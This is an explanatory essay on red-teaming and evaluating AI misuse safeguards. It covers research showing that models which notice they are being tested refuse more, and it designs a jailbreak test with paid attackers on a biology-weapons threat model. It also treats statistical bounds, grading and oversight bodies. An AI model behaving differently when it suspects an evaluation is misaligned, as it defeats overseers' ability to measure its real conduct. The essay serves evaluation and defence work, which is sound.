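Models that reason before answering sometimes write that a request looks like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), researchers cut such sentences from models' reasoning and let the models continue. The models sometimes raised the suspicion again, and they refused more often when they did. When the cut sentence concerned a test of abilities, they refused 54.0% of the time if they raised the suspicion again and 32.9% if they did not. When it concerned a test of safety, the rates were 76.3% and 67.2%.

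This doesn't prove that suspicion causes refusal, because a blatantly harmful request could produce both. In the comparison that came closest to isolating the sentence, keeping it raised refusals by 3.94 percentage points for safety tests and by 0.77 points, which was not statistically significant, for tests of abilities. (The pooled rates for the same groups differ by 7.9 and 12.0 points, so the small effects depend heavily on how the researchers matched the runs.)

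Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, studied neuron activity in open models. Mentions of being tested appeared in the models' reasoning in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. The researchers found the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the same reasoning. When they held those neurons at their ordinary level of activity, the mentions appeared in at most 1.4% of runs.

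Suppressing the neurons linked to test awareness also reduced refusals in one of the models, QwQ-32B, even in runs that had never mentioned a test. The loss of the written remark about being tested explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. About half occurred because the same neurons also contribute directly to refusal. A fall in refusals after suppressing awareness therefore doesn't show that test awareness caused the refusals. The rest of the drop may reflect awareness that the model never put into words, but the evidence for that is weaker, because the detector that Feng and colleagues used for unspoken awareness scored a test text above a non-test text only about 81% of the time.

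The result on training is more worrying. The outputs of another model, OLMo 3, mentioned tests about equally often after each of its first two stages of safety and instruction training, but much more often after reinforcement learning. The evidence comes from one family of models, but companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

A model's awareness that it is being tested distorts the result only if the test looks more artificial than a real attack, as a blunt benchmark prompt does. A long conversation with a persistent red-teamer probably looks much like one with a real attacker, so awareness should distort live red-teaming results less, but this is a guess that still needs to be measured.

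### Setting up an evaluation for biology

A hypothetical company wants to know whether its safeguards would stop someone without biology training from using its chatbot to develop a biological weapon.

The testers first specify the attacker, their access and their budget. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Our testers use that definition and hire 20 people to act as novices, each with ordinary customer accounts and 40 hours. The 20 should be better at jailbreaking than most novices, because a real novice can copy a method from someone else. Clymer and colleagues would also pay them well for success and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company. Setting these terms in advance keeps the company from later dismissing a successful attack as unrealistic.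 However, the result doesn't apply to more capable attackers, such as a trained virologist or a state laboratory.

The 20 attackers target the product that customers use, with every filter switched on, because testing the bare model could make the product look better or worse than it is. Account bans complicate this, because an attacker who keeps losing accounts spends the paid hours opening new ones. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose telling attackers when the system would have banned them and adding a time penalty. A second team measures how long it takes to get a replacement account. If it takes three hours and an attacker would have lost five accounts, the testers add 15 hours to that attacker's time. The second team can't legally try everything a criminal would, so experts have to use their judgment to adjust its figure.

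Next, specialists in biological threats write 80 harmful goals. The company may see 40 of them during development, along with earlier attack reports from ten of the 20 attackers. It sees nothing of the other goals or attackers until the final test. This split shows what the company has overfitted to, as in these invented success rates per goal:

| | Goals the company has seen | Held-out goals |
|---|---|---|
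| Attackers whose methods it has seen | 2% | 4% |
| Held-out attackers | 15% | 18% |

Here the results depend heavily on the attackers and barely on the goals, so the company has patched particular methods without fixing the underlying weakness. With only ten attackers in each row, small differences would be meaningless. Holding material back also leaves the company with only half of its evidence for improving the product.

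Each harmful goal gets a harmless twin, a similar request that a legitimate researcher might make. Without the twins, a system that refuses every biology request would pass. For example, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which concerns prompts disguised by encoding, reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of harmful prompts. Two explanations fitted that result equally well, and only harmless prompts could distinguish them. Writing twins roughly doubles the work, and experts will disagree about some of them.

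### Running it and reporting the result

During the test, the attackers read each reply and change their approach. They may start new conversations, use automated search and combine methods. This guards against the near-zero success rates that fixed attacks produce. It is also the largest expense, since 800 hours at a hypothetical $100 an hour would cost $80,000 before prizes. Another drawback is that no one can repeat the test exactly. The testers also need variety among the 20, because AISI warned in November 2026 that the choice of attacks can make tests of AI monitors misleading.

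Biologists then grade the answers. Clymer and colleagues use a scale from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the same model gives without safeguards, so a jailbreak that produces a useless answer doesn't count as a success. An automatic judge can't replace the biologists. One judge in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* flagged 61% to 70% of replies to plain, harmless prompts as successful jailbreaks, because it was detecting whether the model had refused. Testers can save money by having a model screen the replies first, while the biologists read everything it flags and a random sample of the rest. The testers must also guard the dangerous answers they collect.

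Testers should also run a few sessions against a version of the model with its safeguards off. If attackers fail there too, something is wrong with the test. The same paper warns that "No attack succeeded is what a broken safety evaluation returns by default", and people are unlikely to look for a bug when the result is good.

After each round, the testers replace a third of the goals, so that what the company learned from the old ones becomes less useful. SSP-Bench, a generator built by Deniz and colleagues, shows how to automate part of this. Each new item must fall within the test's subject, have a label that an outside source supports, and pass a quality check. The final selection favours items that differ from those in older tests and items on which models disagree. Favouring disagreement helps to rank models but makes the average failure rate hard to interpret. Our testers want that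 rate, so they should choose goals by their role in the threat, not by whether models disagree on them.

The report gives success against time. These figures for the 20 attackers are again invented:

| Hours spent | Attackers with at least one useful answer | Attackers with a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 10 | 45% | 5% |
| 40 | 70% | 15% |

A company could truthfully advertise that none, 15% or 70% of attackers broke this product. Printing the whole table prevents it from choosing just one of these figures. Readers no longer get a convenient single ranking, because one product may hold up better in the first hour and another over a week.

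### What zero successes can show

The 3/n bound comes from a short calculation. If each of n independent trials has a true chance p of success, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 1,500 trials, the bound is 0.2%. Even with a 0.2% chance per attempt, an attacker would succeed at least once in 1,000 independent attempts about 86% of the time.

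Judges who miss successful attacks weaken the upper bound on the attack success rate. If they miss a quarter, as FAR.AI's did, 1,500 trials with no recorded successes count as about 1,125, and the bound rises from 0.2% to 0.27%.

Dependence between trials matters more. One person's attempts resemble each other, so 50 attempts by one attacker are worth fewer than one attempt each by 50. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

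effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of trials per attacker and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. Suppose 30 attackers make 50 attempts each. With ρ at 0.1, their 1,500 trials are worth about 254, and the bound is 1.2%. If each attacker's method either always works or never does, ρ is 1, and the bound is about 10%.

Testers can estimate this similarity from the data when there are some successes to analyse. Generalized linear mixed models, which the US standards institute NIST recommends in its report AI 800-3, are suitable for this. They separate the sources of variation in a set of results, such as the difficulty of individual questions. NIST tried them on 22 leading AI models and three popular benchmarks. Testers could include differences between attackers as another source of variation.

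The 3/n bound covers only attacks drawn from the same source as those in the test, and no formula can account for a kind of attack that nobody tried. For example, FAR.AI's 1,500 failed attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol put no limit on what AISI's experts could find, since they weren't drawing from FAR.AI's list of techniques.

### Choosing where to spend more trials

Running the same number of trials on every prompt wastes money when some answers are already clear. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier results to choose which prompt to send next.

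Let θ be the chance that a model refuses a given prompt. If the tester begins by treating every value of θ as equally likely, then after r refusals in n trials the updated estimate is

θ ~ Beta(1 + r, 1 + n − r)

a curve that narrows as trials accumulate. Suppose the tester wants to count the prompts that the model refuses more than 80% of the time. For each prompt, the curve gives a probability γ that θ is at or below 80%, and γ(1 − γ) measures the remaining doubt. It is largest when γ is one half. The next trial goes to the prompt where one more reply should reduce the doubt most.

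Suppose a model refused one prompt in all ten trials and another in eight of ten. For the first, γ is about 9%, and another trial would reduce the doubt by 0.003 on average. For the second, γ is about 62% and the expected reduction is 0.010, so the tester sends the second prompt again.

On two benchmarks for agents, this method needed 43% to 44% fewer replies than testing every prompt equally often. When Kher and colleagues sent GPT-4o mini 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, the method reduced the number of replies needed by 54% to 84% with thresholds of 80% or lower, but made no significant difference at 95%. A model has to refuse a prompt about 13 times in a row before a tester can be 95% sure that its chance of refusing that prompt is above 80%, and about 58 times before the tester can be as sure that it is above 95%. When a model refuses nearly everything, nearly every prompt therefore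 needs about 58 trials at the 95% threshold.

The analysis also found a 90% probability that GPT-4o mini refused at least one of the harmful prompts less than 2% of the time, a weakness that an average refusal rate would hide.

The method assumes a fixed set of independent prompts, each with a constant chance of refusal. A human attacker who learns from failure breaks that assumption, so the method shouldn't be used to allocate the hours of the 20 people in the biology test. It suits the next stage, when someone has found a jailbreak and the testers want to know how reliably that jailbreak works across all 80 goals.

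### British and American guidance

The UK AI Security Institute published its principles for safeguard evaluation in February 2025. Under these principles, a developer should state what its safeguards must achieve, list them, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether all this is enough. Third parties should gather the evidence or check it. The biology test fits within these steps but is much more specific, because the principles are meant for any kind of threat and don't specify how many attackers or hours a test needs. Static tests count as one form of evidence among several.

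The safety case by Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute, goes on to ask whether the measured delay is long enough to matter. Its model estimates the yearly harm that an AI assistant adds:

U = aD × ∫ [p₁(t) − p₀(t)] f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The chance of success after time t is p₁ with the protected assistant and p₀ with no assistant. The paper prints the wrong curve in the second term, evidently by mistake. Safeguards reduce p₁ by slowing each attacker down.

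Suppose an attacker needs 200 answers for a project and would normally get ten a day, finishing in 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes two hours per answer, the attacker needs another 400 hours, or 50 working days, and many would give up. A universal jailbreak that takes seven hours to find and then works every time adds less than one day. The safety case therefore requires a curve of answers obtained against hours spent, not just the time to the first break.

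To prevent overfitting, Clymer and colleagues bar the developer from training on the red team's messages, except through the same routine patching that the product receives. But patches arrive faster in the test, after every three successful answers or every 24 hours, than in the product, where they arrive every 24 hours. They consider this fair because experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. If the experts are wrong, someone with a new jailbreak could collect all 200 answers before the product's first patch, and the test would overstate the protection.

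After release, the red team keeps working, and the developer promises to fix or restrict the product within a month of a warning. In an illustrative simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and they leave open what to do about harms that need only a few answers or a few days. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this approach as one of several. The approach's main advantage over the principles is that a company can set a risk threshold in advance and refuse to release a product whose risk exceeds it.

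American guidance is less developed on this point. In January 2026, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, released a draft of NIST AI 800-2 and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmarks, and guidelines for other kinds of evaluation should follow. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its newer guidance, described in Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, covers AI agents that escape their operators' controls during training or testing. Neither document is a guide to red-teaming safeguards against misuse. An international best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes safeguard testing,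 including automated refusal tests.

### Secrecy, comparison, publication and independence

A private test is hard to overfit, but it is also hard for outsiders to check. Readers have to trust Gray Swan about its private items, for example. The biology testers could publish their grading rules and the harmless twins, and let a second organisation rerun the rest in confidence. That organisation can be a government body. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new US programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text.

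A held-out goal also stops being fully secret the first time testers use it on a closed model, because they have to send the prompts to the developer's servers. The developer could agree to keep no logs, but account monitoring needs them, and with monitoring switched off, testers would no longer be testing the real product. Replacing the goals is a better solution.

Replacing the goals makes progress harder to track, because a lower success rate may only mean that the new goals are harder. Testers can account for this by running last year's product on the new goals. Suppose attackers succeeded on 8% of the old goals against last year's product and 6% of the new goals against this year's. If they succeed on 12% of the new goals against last year's product, the fair comparison is 12% with 6%. This works only while last year's product is still available with its original safeguards, and attackers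 who have improved in the meantime can still distort the result.

Publishing a working attack lets other researchers verify it, but it also lets criminals use it. In biology, preventing misuse should take priority. Testers can publish the class of attack and the success rates, and send the details privately to every developer whose product might share the weakness. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that FAR.AI held back some of its attacks. Withholding attacks also keeps them useful for later tests.

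Independence is the hardest of these problems because the best access comes from the company under test. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, and that developers often supplied models with reduced safeguards or none. Graders need such models as a baseline for useful answers, but testing them measures what a model can do rather than how well its usual safeguards protect it. A company can also end access under a voluntary agreement if it dislikes the findings.

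A public body faces its own pressures. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said its staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. Even a good evaluation does little to inform customers if nobody outside government can read it.

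One partial remedy is to run two tests. A team with privileged access runs the main test, and a smaller team runs the other using ordinary accounts it buys without asking the company's permission. The second team will learn less about why an attack failed, but it can check that the company gave the first team the same product it sells.

### What a cheap static test is still good for

Few companies can spend $80,000 on attackers every time they change a model, and they don't need to. A fixed list of plain requests runs in minutes and is very good at detecting accidental damage. If a model refused 990 of 1,000 harmful requests last week and refuses 950 today, an update has almost certainly damaged something. For this purpose the list should stay the same, unlike a security test, which needs to change. Overfitting does limited harm here because the company is looking for sudden drops, not proof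 that the model can resist attackers.

Static lists are also suitable for measuring over-refusal, where the people asking are not trying to defeat the system, and for comparisons on a small budget. NIST similarly says that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective but help organisations that are short of time, expertise or money.

They are also useful for screening. The biology testers should send their 80 goals as plain requests before hiring experts, because no expert is needed to break into a model that already answers them.
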